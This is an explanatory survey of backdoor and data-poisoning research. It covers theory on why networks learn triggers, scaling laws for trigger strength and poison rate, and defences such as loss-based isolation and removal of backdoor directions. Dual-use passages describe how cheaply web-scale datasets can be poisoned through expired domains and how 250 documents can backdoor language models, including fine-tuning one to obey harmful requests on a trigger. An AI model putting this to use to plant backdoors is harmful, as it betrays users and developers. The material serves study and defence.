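Estimates of how much smoothing reduces clean accuracy vary widely. Wang and colleagues smoothed the CIFAR-10 training images with a small Gaussian filter, which reduced their attack's success rate to 26% but also cut clean accuracy by 17 points. Yang and colleagues disabled a checkerboard trigger with a filter of the same size and lost only about 1.5 points of clean accuracy. The two teams used different networks and triggers, so blurring doesn't always cause the larger loss.

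*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) tested changes to the triggered images at test time. The sinusoid still worked after blurring, which is consistent with the calculation above, and after most other changes, but not after JPEG compression at quality 75. That failure is harder to explain, because JPEG mainly discards detail finer than this wave.

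Compression can also stop a backdoor from forming. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, point out that most experiments train directly on the altered pixels, whereas real datasets usually pass through a format such as JPEG first. They found that stronger compression greatly reduced the success of many invisible triggers, as did removing high frequencies from the test images.

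Their attacker responds by controlling how the poisoned images are compressed. Some formats let the sender store certain regions with more data, which distorts them less. The attacker can use this to protect the areas that carry an existing trigger, or make the uneven distortion itself the trigger. Either way, the victim receives a valid file that ordinary software can open.

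## Why does ordinary training pick up the trigger?

Training can lower the loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, so a network can learn a trigger just as it learns a wing or a wheel. This doesn't explain how the same network can classify clean images correctly and still follow the attacker's rule, or why 20 poisoned images are enough for one trigger while 1,250 fail for another. Researchers have looked for answers in model capacity, learning speed and the data itself.

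### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask when a family of classifiers can learn a backdoor and still classify ordinary data correctly. They consider a two-class problem. The attacker takes examples from one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, and gives them the other label. The learner picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

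Their central idea is memorisation capacity. Take k separate sets of inputs and give each set either label. If, for every such choice of labels, the family contains a classifier that gives each set its chosen label and still agrees with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1, the family can memorise those k sets. Its memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. They prove two theorems about it:

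- If the capacity is at least one, counting only sets of triggered inputs that the attacker can produce, a successful backdoor attack exists. The number of poisoned examples it needs depends on the complexity of the family and on the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data.
- If this capacity is zero, no attack can succeed.

As a small linear example, suppose each image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Birds have x₁ = −1, trucks have x₁ = 1, and x₂ is always 0. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "truck" if the result is positive and "bird" if it is negative. To classify these clean images correctly, w₁ must be positive, but w₂ can be anything.

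The attacker now sets x₂ to 1 on some trucks and labels them "bird". To fit these images, the classifier needs w₁ + w₂ < 0. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2 satisfy this without changing any answer on clean images:

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | −1 | 0 | −1 | bird |
| Truck | 1 | 0 | 1 | truck |
| Truck with trigger | 1 | 1 | −1 | bird |

The corner pixel in the BadNets digit experiments was an unused coordinate of this kind, because it is dark in every clean image. If ordinary images also varied along x₂, changing w₂ would tilt the boundary and misclassify some of them. Manoj and Blum prove that a class of linear classifiers has zero capacity when the data fill a solid convex region. When the data occupy only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. If d is large enough, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker needs no knowledge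 of the data.

A classifier can also have spare capacity without unused coordinates. For example, if a classifier on a line can switch its answer up to d times and the true rule switches only s times, it can memorise at least (d − s)/2 extra sets, rounded down, because each exception uses two switches. Deep networks are flexible enough that they probably have spare capacity for almost any trigger.

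The theorems cover only poison with wrong labels, and the example shows why correctly labeled poison is different. If the attacker adds the trigger to birds and leaves their label unchanged, classifying them correctly requires −w₁ + w₂ < 0, which already holds when w₂ is zero. The classifier is able to represent the backdoor, but it can fit the training data without learning it.

### The cost of a faint trigger

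Fitting a fainter trigger takes a larger weight. If the trigger sets x₂ to 0.1 instead of 1, w₂ has to be below −10w₁. Many training programs add a penalty for large weights to the loss, which is a form of regularisation. If this penalty is strong enough, it can outweigh the reduction in loss from fitting the poisoned examples, and the model then doesn't learn the backdoor.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied this by giving the poisoned images a weight β in the loss:

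loss on clean images + β × loss on poisoned images + λ × penalty on large weights

"Backdoor Learning Curves" plots the loss on triggered test images as β, the weight of the poisoned images in training, increases from 0 to 1. If this backdoor learning curve falls steeply, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned images have little weight. The slope at β = 0 is therefore a measure of vulnerability, and for simple models it can be calculated without retraining on poisoned data.

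The simple models sorted images into two classes and were trained on 1,500 images. Stronger regularisation made the curve flatter, while more poison and a larger or more visible trigger made it steeper. With some settings, the model classified clean images well but mostly failed to learn the backdoor. Fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was larger or more visible. In the linear models, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor, and for digits the new large weights were in the corner with the trigger.

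Cinà and colleagues also retrained two pretrained networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. ResNet50 is the larger of the two. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, in per cent, when 5% or 15% of the training set was poisoned:

| Network | Passes through the data | 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 41.6 | 88.0 |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 72.0 | 94.4 |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 52.6 | 88.9 |
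| ResNet50 | 50 | 80.7 | 95.1 |

The larger network learned the backdoor better, especially with less poison. It was also more accurate on clean images, so an owner who chose the smaller one for safety would lose some accuracy. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because the two networks started from different pretrained features, and longer training also repeats each poisoned image more often.

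The slope was much less informative for these networks than for the simple models. For ResNet18 after ten passes, the estimate closest to β = 0 was 0.9955 on a scale that ends at 1, whether 5% or 15% of the data was poisoned, even though the backdoor worked 42% of the time in one case and 88% in the other.

Turner and colleagues used the same ResNet for the 75 mislabelled images that worked and the 1,250 correctly labelled ones that mostly didn't, so neither complexity nor capacity can explain why stamping correctly labelled birds failed.

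### How quickly networks learn the trigger

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, including the BadNets patch and the blended pattern, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell more slowly for the sinusoid and for two attacks that target the network's internal features. With the patch, it fell faster when a larger share of the data was poisoned.

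One explanation is that clean data always contain some difficult images, while the poisoned images repeat one simple connection between a pattern and a label. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds that poisoned images change the parameters in a consistent direction. A hundred changes of equal size add up to 100 times the size of one change if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times if their directions are random. The changes from clean images of one class fall somewhere in between.

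The 2026 paper used this in a defence that adds a shallow branch to the network, which learned the poisoned images first. The paper attributes this partly to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones.

Li, Koren and colleagues turned the difference in speed into a training method:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, train normally on each image whose loss is above 0.5. If the loss falls below 0.5, reverse the update so that it rises again. Clean images stay near this threshold, while poisoned images tend to drop through it.
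2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train on all the data for 60 passes to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, keep reducing the loss on the other images but increase it on the ones set aside.

On CIFAR-10, the second step sets aside 500 images, although 5,000 are poisoned. This can be enough because all the poisoned images share a trigger and a target label, so breaking the connection between the two on some images weakens it for the rest.

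The threshold matters because many clean images also have a low loss after 20 passes, even though poisoned images have a lower loss on average. Without the threshold, only 26% of the CIFAR-10 images set aside contained the patch, compared with 10% in a random sample. With it, every image set aside was poisoned.

The method reduced the success rate of the patch from 100% to 3.0%, the sinusoid from 99.5% to 0.1%, and the label-consistent attack from 99.8% to zero. The blended pattern still succeeded 16.2% of the time. Li, Koren and colleagues suspect that blended patterns and sinusoids are harder to remove because they resemble natural variation in the background. This doesn't fit their CIFAR-10 results, where the method almost eliminated the sinusoid attack. The network had learned the sinusoid more slowly than the blended pattern, so the speed of learning doesn't reliably predict how well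 the method works.

Networks don't always learn poisoned images before clean ones. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) added cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Cover images contradict the poisoned images and make the trigger harder to learn, and the network fitted the clean images first. Guo and colleagues also consider early learning an unreliable sign of poison when the trigger is small or the poison rate is low. They tested earlier defences, including some that rely on early learning, against three attacks. Against each defence, at least one attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

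*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracked mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, during training and found a different pattern for each type of attack. By this measure, the visible BadNets patch integrated into the model more smoothly than many invisible triggers.

Learning speed also can't explain why merely stamping the patch on correctly labelled images fails, because the patch is just as simple on a correctly labelled bird as on a mislabelled truck.

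### Is a trigger just another feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other images.

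Their second example involves no tampering with the training data. Adding a small picture of a tennis ball to an image of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers made a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer".

Such natural triggers are common. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made a clean ImageNet classifier mistake 78% of hummingbirds for juncos, which are small birds. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. The paper also reports that in one round of TrojAI, a US government competition to detect backdoored models, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

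The tennis ball is the weaker of the two examples from Khaddaj and colleagues, because the altered image does contain a tennis ball, which makes the classifier's answer defensible. Manoj and Blum exclude such cases by requiring that a trigger leave the true class unchanged. The hat is a stronger example because adding one doesn't turn a dog into a cat, yet a collection of photographs nobody has tampered with could happen to contain many cats in hats. A person can see that the hat is irrelevant, but the images and labels alone don't show this.

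Detection can still work if the defender has some extra information. Liu, Shen and colleagues use a few clean images from each class to find the neurons that distinguish one class from another. If a suspected trigger acts mainly through those neurons, they treat it as natural. This removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms from an existing detector, but also made it miss up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. An attacker could probably exploit the rule by building a trigger from features of the target class, much as Narcissus does.

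Khaddaj and colleagues make a different assumption for their own detector, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as any property that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average margin in favour of the given label on images with the feature, when the training set contains k such images. Then

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

This is the benefit of adding one more image with the feature. Another photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, while another photograph with grass in it changes little. The argument for the assumption is that a trigger does nothing without poisoned images and works well with all of them, so the trigger's effect must rise steeply somewhere in between.

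To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 set. They used these networks to estimate how each training image affects predictions on the others, then searched for a group of images that improve predictions on one another by an unusually large amount. After they removed the most suspicious images and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% in all eight tests. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

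The argument can fail because g may rise steeply at a different k from the one measured. In one test with wrong labels and a poison rate of 5%, half the poison was enough for the backdoor to work fully. Adding one more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero and barely separated poisoned images from clean ones. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem.

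Khaddaj and colleagues also tested adding the trigger to correctly labelled images without otherwise perturbing them. Feature strength identified the poisoned images very well, even though the attack was fairly weak. In the stronger of two such tests, the model classified 52% of triggered images correctly. This is because feature strength measures how much the trigger helps with images that have both the trigger and the target label, such as stamped birds, whereas the attacker needs the trigger to override the evidence in a picture of a truck.

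### Why some patterns work much better than others

Natural variation in the data explains part of the difference between patterns. In a linear model trained on squared error with a penalty λ, the weight on the trigger direction is

w = covariance with the label / (variance along the direction + λ)

as long as this direction is uncorrelated with the others. The covariance measures how closely the trigger and the label go together. If clean images already vary a lot along that direction, the variance is large and the weight stays small, because a large one would disturb the answers on clean images. The penalty λ has the same effect, which matches what Cinà and colleagues found.

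*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily faint trigger along it can succeed. Flynn and colleagues find the same tendency in their model, which learns the trigger less strongly when they increase the natural variance along the trigger direction and hold everything else fixed.

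This fits the results for the ramp, which worked on digits but not on photographs of traffic signs, and for the checkerboard from Yang and colleagues, which worked where random noise of the same strength failed.

The checkerboard worked even on images that were easy to recognise, although Turner and colleagues blamed the failure of plain stamping on images being too easy. One possible reason is that a network can respond strongly to a checkerboard without changing its predictions on clean images, so even the weak training signal from an easy image is enough for it to learn the trigger.

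The face recognition results are harder to explain this way. Photographs vary mostly in broad areas of light and colour, which also make up much of a cartoon like Hello Kitty. Random noise contains more fine detail, so it should be the easier trigger. It was easier on VGG-Face, where only the last layer was trained, but not on DeepID, which Chen and colleagues trained from scratch. With 115 poisoned images and the same blend ratio at test time, Hello Kitty worked more than twice as often as the noise on DeepID.

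The size of the change in the training images can't explain this either, because the cartoon was blended in more faintly than the noise. The theory probably falls short because it treats an image as a list of numbers fed into a simple model. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels through many layers, which may preserve the broad shapes of a cartoon while averaging out much of the noise. Feature strength could measure the difference between the two patterns, but only after someone had trained networks on both.

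## How many poisoned images are needed, and how strong must the trigger be?

Poisoning more images makes a spot check more likely to find one, and a stronger trigger is easier to see. An attacker can partly make up for a lower poison rate p with a higher trigger strength s. Two theoretical papers from 2026 calculate how these quantities affect an attack. They seem to disagree about whether a stronger trigger always helps, but this is mainly because one varies the strength in training and test together, while the other varies it only in training.

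### Less poison, stronger trigger

Seddik and Seddik consider two classes of data points, each normally distributed around its own mean. The attacker moves a share p of one class a distance s in a fixed direction v and relabels those points as the other class. At test time, the attacker moves new points by the same distance. Because p is a share of the source class, it is twice the poisoned share of the whole training set.

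Their model is a single artificial neuron that gives each point x the score

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

and picks the class from the sign of the score. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second measures x along a direction u and squares the result. Holding β at zero leaves only the linear part, which roughly describes a network with frozen features. Training β as well, with u chosen to pick up the trigger, stands for a network that learns its own features.

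With frozen features, the poisoned points tilt the weights w towards the trigger direction by an amount proportional to p × s. A triggered test point lies a distance s further along that direction, so its score moves by an amount proportional to p × s². To keep the attack equally successful as p falls, the attacker has to keep p × s² constant, which gives

s ∝ p^(−1/2)

With a learned feature, training makes β proportional to p × s², and the squared measurement of a triggered test point grows with s² as well. The score therefore moves by an amount proportional to p × s⁴, which gives

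s ∝ p^(−1/4)

The table shows how much stronger the trigger has to be when the attacker poisons less data:

| Reduction in poison | Frozen features | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 3.2 times stronger | 1.8 times stronger |
| 100 times less | 10 times stronger | 3.2 times stronger |
| 10,000 times less | 100 times stronger | 10 times stronger |

The learned feature helps much less when the trigger is faint. Let A be the trigger strength in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger direction. According to the formulas for small p, the trigger's contribution to the success rate is 1 + A²/2 times as large with the learned feature as without it. This factor is 13.5 when A is 5 but about 1.1 when A is 0.5. The exponent −1/4 therefore applies to triggers that stand out clearly from natural variation.

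In this model, no trigger strength makes the attack succeed every time. If the clean classifier is 93% accurate, the success rate levels off at about 98.5% for small p, with or without the learned feature. In either case, clean accuracy falls by at most order p², which is very little.

Seddik and Seddik chose the direction u instead of learning it in training. When they trained all the parameters together in one setting, the overlap with the ideal direction was 95% of the maximum for a trigger of four standard deviations and 64% for a trigger of sixteen. The success rate was still within three percentage points of the best possible, so choosing u in advance seems fairly harmless.

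### What the image experiments tested

For the image experiments, Seddik and Seddik used pairs of classes from three datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the mean and variation of each pair, then trained the neuron on 10,000 artificial points drawn from normal distributions with the same values, rather than on the images themselves.

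They varied p from 1% to 36% and searched for the smallest s that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with the learned feature and −1/2 without it. At p = 1% and s = 3, the attack on the CIFAR-10 pair succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 28% without it. The linear model already misclassified about 34% of clean points, so its 28% success rate is not evidence of a backdoor.

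For the MNIST pair, Seddik and Seddik report a clean accuracy of 97% with the learned feature and 85% without it, but their theory predicts almost the same accuracy for both. No classifier can beat the best linear one on normally distributed data of this kind. The two models probably differed in some other way, which may also have contributed to the gap in attack success. In a separate experiment that supports the main claim more directly, a neural network needed a weaker trigger when it learned its features than when they were frozen, at every poison rate and on all the datasets.

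Their discussion of trigger directions contradicts their own formula. In both laws, the required strength is proportional to 1/T, where

T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

and Σ describes how the clean data vary within a class. If the data have variance λ along v and this variation is unrelated to the other directions, then T = 1/√λ and the required strength is proportional to √λ. A direction with variance 4 therefore needs a trigger four times as strong as one with variance 1/4. Seddik and Seddik write that directions with large variance are cheaper for the attacker, but the formula gives the opposite result. It also agrees with the earlier statistical work, which found that the best triggers lie where clean data vary least.

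In the image experiments, Seddik and Seddik put the trigger in the direction of greatest variance to represent a stealthy attacker, but by their formula, an attacker needs the strongest trigger in that direction.

### When a stronger trigger backfires

Flynn and colleagues vary the trigger's strength in training but keep it fixed at test time. This fits an attacker who can edit training images freely but can only put a small sticker on a real sign. They also study two normally distributed classes, but with linear classifiers and a penalty on large weights. The number of values in each image is comparable to the number of training images, and p is a share of the whole training set.

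For a classifier trained on squared error, the weight it learns to give the trigger is approximately

h(s) = a s / (b + c s²)

where a, b and c don't depend on s. The weight first rises with s, reaches its highest value at s = √(b/c), and then falls. A very faint trigger is hard to tell apart from natural variation, so the classifier learns little about it. A very strong trigger is so obvious that even a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned images.

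Images that the classifier already gets clearly right hardly change the weights, which is also why correctly labelled birds with a patch had little influence. With the logistic loss, an image's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^m), where the margin m is the score in favour of the image's label. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

Suppose training stops changing the weight once the trigger adds 5 to the margin. If the training trigger has strength 1, the weight has to reach 5, but with strength 10 it only has to reach 0.5. At test time, a trigger of strength 1 then moves the score by 5 in the first model and by only 0.5 in the second, so training with the stronger trigger has produced a weaker backdoor.

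Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the trigger used in training. When the trigger is very faint, fitting the poisoned images is almost like fitting ordinary mislabelled images, and this seemed to explain why clean accuracy dropped with the faintest Hello Kitty pattern. With a stronger trigger, the classifier can fit the poisoned images by learning the trigger, with little change to its other weights.

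In the theory, this effect depends on a limited number of training images, which leaves random noise in the learned weights. Flynn and colleagues estimate that this noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance in a CIFAR-10 classifier's scores. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, which removes the noise and may be why they found almost no change in clean accuracy.

Flynn and colleagues tested their predictions on a ResNet-18, using only the airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. They split the 12,000 images into about 9,600 for training and 2,400 for testing. They added a 2 by 2 pixel patch to 5% of the training images, all airplanes, and relabelled them as automobiles. They varied the patch's strength from 0 to 1.5 in training and kept it at 0.5 in testing. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a strength of 0.5 changes each colour value in the patch by about 37 levels, and 1.5 changes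 it by about 110.

They trained each network for 50 passes through the data and repeated the experiment with 25 random splits. As the theory predicts, clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while the attack success rate peaked and then fell. They also replaced the patch with 20 patterns along which the images varied by different amounts, using a strength of 0.5 in both training and test. Those along which the images varied little worked best. Given the repeated runs, the peak is unlikely to be due to chance, but every run used one network architecture, two classes, wrong labels and a single poison rate.

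### Strength in training and strength at test time

Write s_train for the trigger's strength in training and s_test for its strength at test time. In a linear model, the trigger moves a test image's score by

s_test × h(s_train)

The table shows this shift when a, b and c are all set to 1:

| s_train | s_test = 1 | s_test = 3 | s_test = s_train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
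| 2 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

With s_test fixed, the shift peaks when s_train is 1, as Flynn and colleagues found. If both strengths increase together, the shift keeps growing but levels off, which matches the ceiling Seddik and Seddik calculated. Once a model is trained, raising s_test always increases the shift, which is why Chen and colleagues, Turner and colleagues, and Barni and colleagues all got better results from a stronger trigger at test time.

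When p and s_train are small, the shift is proportional to p × s_train × s_test with frozen features, and to p × s_train² × s_test² with the learned feature of Seddik and Seddik. In both cases, an attacker who halves the training strength has to double the test strength to get the same shift.

The best training strength also depends on the amount of poison. In the formula from Flynn and colleagues, c is roughly proportional to p when p is small, so the best s_train rises as p falls, again in proportion to p^(−1/2). Chen and colleagues' results from blending a random pattern into faces weakly support this. When they tested at a blend ratio of 0.2, training at 0.2 worked better than training at 0.1 with 115 poisoned images, but slightly worse with 1,154.

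### Does the number of poisoned images matter, or their share?

If a training set doubles in size and the attacker adds no more poisoned images, p halves. In both 2026 theories, the result depends on p, so for a trigger of fixed strength, an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned images in a dataset ten times as large.

Language models don't seem to follow this rule. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

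The larger models trained on more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the extra clean text. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. For a given number of poisoned documents, the attack worked about equally well whatever the amount of text.

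Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success rate depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. All these tests used fairly simple behaviours, and the researchers leave open whether more complex ones would need more poisoned examples.

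Seddik and Seddik present their law as the theoretical counterpart of this result, but it doesn't predict a constant number of poisoned examples. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, their law requires a trigger about 2.1 times as strong with the learned feature, or 4.5 times without it. Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen the trigger for larger models. The law can explain why diluting the poison weakens the attack less than a linear model would suggest, but not why the attack hardly weakens at all.

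The theorem by Manoj and Blum fits better, because the number of poisoned examples it requires doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. It assumes a learner that makes as few training errors as possible. Such a learner will fit the poisoned examples however many clean ones there are, provided it can fit both. The models in the 2026 theories instead minimise an average loss and are too inflexible to fit every example, so clean data can outweigh the poison. Large networks are probably closer to the learner in the theorem.

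Carlini and Terzis (2021) provide the closest image evidence in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained encoders on captioned images and found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well among 50,000 images and among 3 million, but 75 became less effective at 2 million or more. This suggests that a fixed number of poisoned images can be enough as the dataset grows if it is comfortably above the minimum, but that adding clean images weakens the attack when the number is near the minimum.

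In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. The success rate changed considerably, so they consider the share a poor way to compare attacks. Larger datasets contained more poisoned images, but success showed no consistent trend with size, so the number of poisoned images doesn't determine success on its own either. They tested attacks that keep the original labels, including two without triggers, so the results may not apply to attacks that add a patch and change the label.

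The number of images an attacker needs also depends heavily on the victim's network. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues with 800 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded 69% of the time on a variant of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, but only 18% on a ResNet-18. Ordinary data augmentation greatly weakened all four attacks they tested.

A patch can work with very few poisoned images under good conditions. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), the attacker put the patch on CIFAR-10 images near the boundary between classes. The attack succeeded 91.8% of the time with 50 images and 98.4% with 500. Karayalçin and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set for vision transformers, which is at least 500 images on the datasets they chose, but some triggers succeeded only 40 to 70% of the time. The triggers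 and training programs also differed between the two studies, so the transformer may not be the only reason for the lower success rates.

The share of poisoned images can be just as misleading on its own. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three image triggers, including the patch and the blended pattern, on a model that answers questions about pictures. All three had a success rate of 0% when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned and almost 100% when half was. But 0.1% is 50 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 and 400,000 in one with 400 million images. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from that of their share, researchers would have to train the same classifier with the same trigger on datasets of several sizes, as Souly and colleagues did for text.

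### Buying part of a dataset

How easily an attacker can poison a very large dataset depends partly on whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed share of the data. If a few hundred images are enough at any dataset size, larger datasets are easier targets because they offer more places to put the images. If the share matters, the attacker needs to control far more of the data.

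*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that poisoning even a fixed share of a dataset can be cheap. Many large image datasets contain only a web address and a caption or person's name for each image, so anyone who uses them has to download the images. Some of the domains have expired since the maintainers compiled the list, so an attacker can buy one and put different images at the listed addresses.

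At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in the first dataset and 75,000 in the second. The table shows what an attacker could have bought for $1,000, based on domains for sale in August 2022:

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
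| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that could be bought for less than $1,000, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year.

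The buyer can't change the captions or names on the list, but can make them wrong by replacing the images. An address listed under one person's name can return a picture of someone else wearing the trigger. But the buyer needs enough addresses with the label the attack targets, and the cheapest domains may not have them.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests to see whether people still downloaded it. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They served no poisoned images, and a search of two datasets found no sign that anyone else had used the method.

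They simulated an attack by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M. Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made an image-text encoder misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attack targeted single pictures and used no trigger, so it doesn't show that 1,000 images would be enough for a backdoor at that scale.

Dataset maintainers can prevent such replacements by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Users can then discard any download that doesn't match. But websites also resize, compress and replace images for ordinary reasons. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within months of its release, so discarding every mismatch would have removed more than 40% of the dataset. The maintainers of the larger LAION-5B published hashes, but only of the addresses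 and captions, which stay the same when an attacker replaces the image.

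## Where inside the network is the backdoor stored?

The backdoor is stored in the network's weights, along with anything else the network learned from the poisoned images. In the BadNets road-sign network, a few neurons responded only to the sticker. But a backdoor can also use neurons that respond to ordinary images, so a search for neurons that respond only to the trigger can miss it. A more general method measures how the trigger changes the activations of a whole layer (the list of its neurons' outputs for one image).

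### Subtracting one average from another

The researcher runs a set of clean images through the network, then runs the same images with the trigger added. At a chosen layer, they average the activations with the trigger and subtract the average without it. The result is the backdoor direction:

r = average of [ h(T(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h(x) stands for the activations for image x. Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the researcher uses three images:

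| Image | Without trigger | With trigger | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | (1, 2) | (3, 6) | (2, 4) |
| Dog | (2, 0) | (6, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Ship | (0, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Average | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |

The backdoor direction is (3, 4). Adding it to the clean dog gives (5, 4), which is close to the dog with the trigger. Subtracting it from the triggered dog gives (3, 0), which is close to the clean dog. Neither match is exact, because the trigger shifts each image a little differently. If it shifted images in opposite directions, the average shift could be near zero even though the trigger worked on all of them.

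Researchers call adding or subtracting the direction "steering". Adding it tests whether the direction is enough to produce the target label, and subtracting it tests whether a triggered image gets its correct label back.

They can also remove the direction from the weights. A layer with weight matrix W turns its input z into Wz. After scaling r to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8) in the example, the researcher replaces W with

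W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The term rᵀW picks out the part of the layer's output that lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part. Since rᵀr = 1, rᵀW_new is zero, so the layer's output has no component along r for any image. In the example, this reduces the distance between the clean and triggered activations from 4.5 to 0.8 for the truck, from 5.7 to 0.8 for the dog and from 5 to 0 for the ship. The network also loses any ordinary information it carried along r, which is one of only two dimensions in the example but one of hundreds in a real layer.

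### Thirty-three vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues tested all this on vision transformers from BackdoorBench, each of which had a dirty-label backdoor with one target class. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. So they applied the formula, with the same r, to the matrix that creates the tokens and to every matrix that later adds to them. They took r from the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer.

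These are the averages for the 33 models whose trigger originally worked at least 90% of the time, in per cent:

| Dataset | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Correct on triggered images after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
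| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

Most of the remaining 6.7% comes from the blended pattern on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training set poisoned, that attack still succeeded 53.9% of the time after the removal. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%.

Steering was less effective than removal. Adding the direction to all the tokens of clean images produced the target label 93.7% of the time, but subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for only 53.8% of them. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the steering, which can affect the results a lot.

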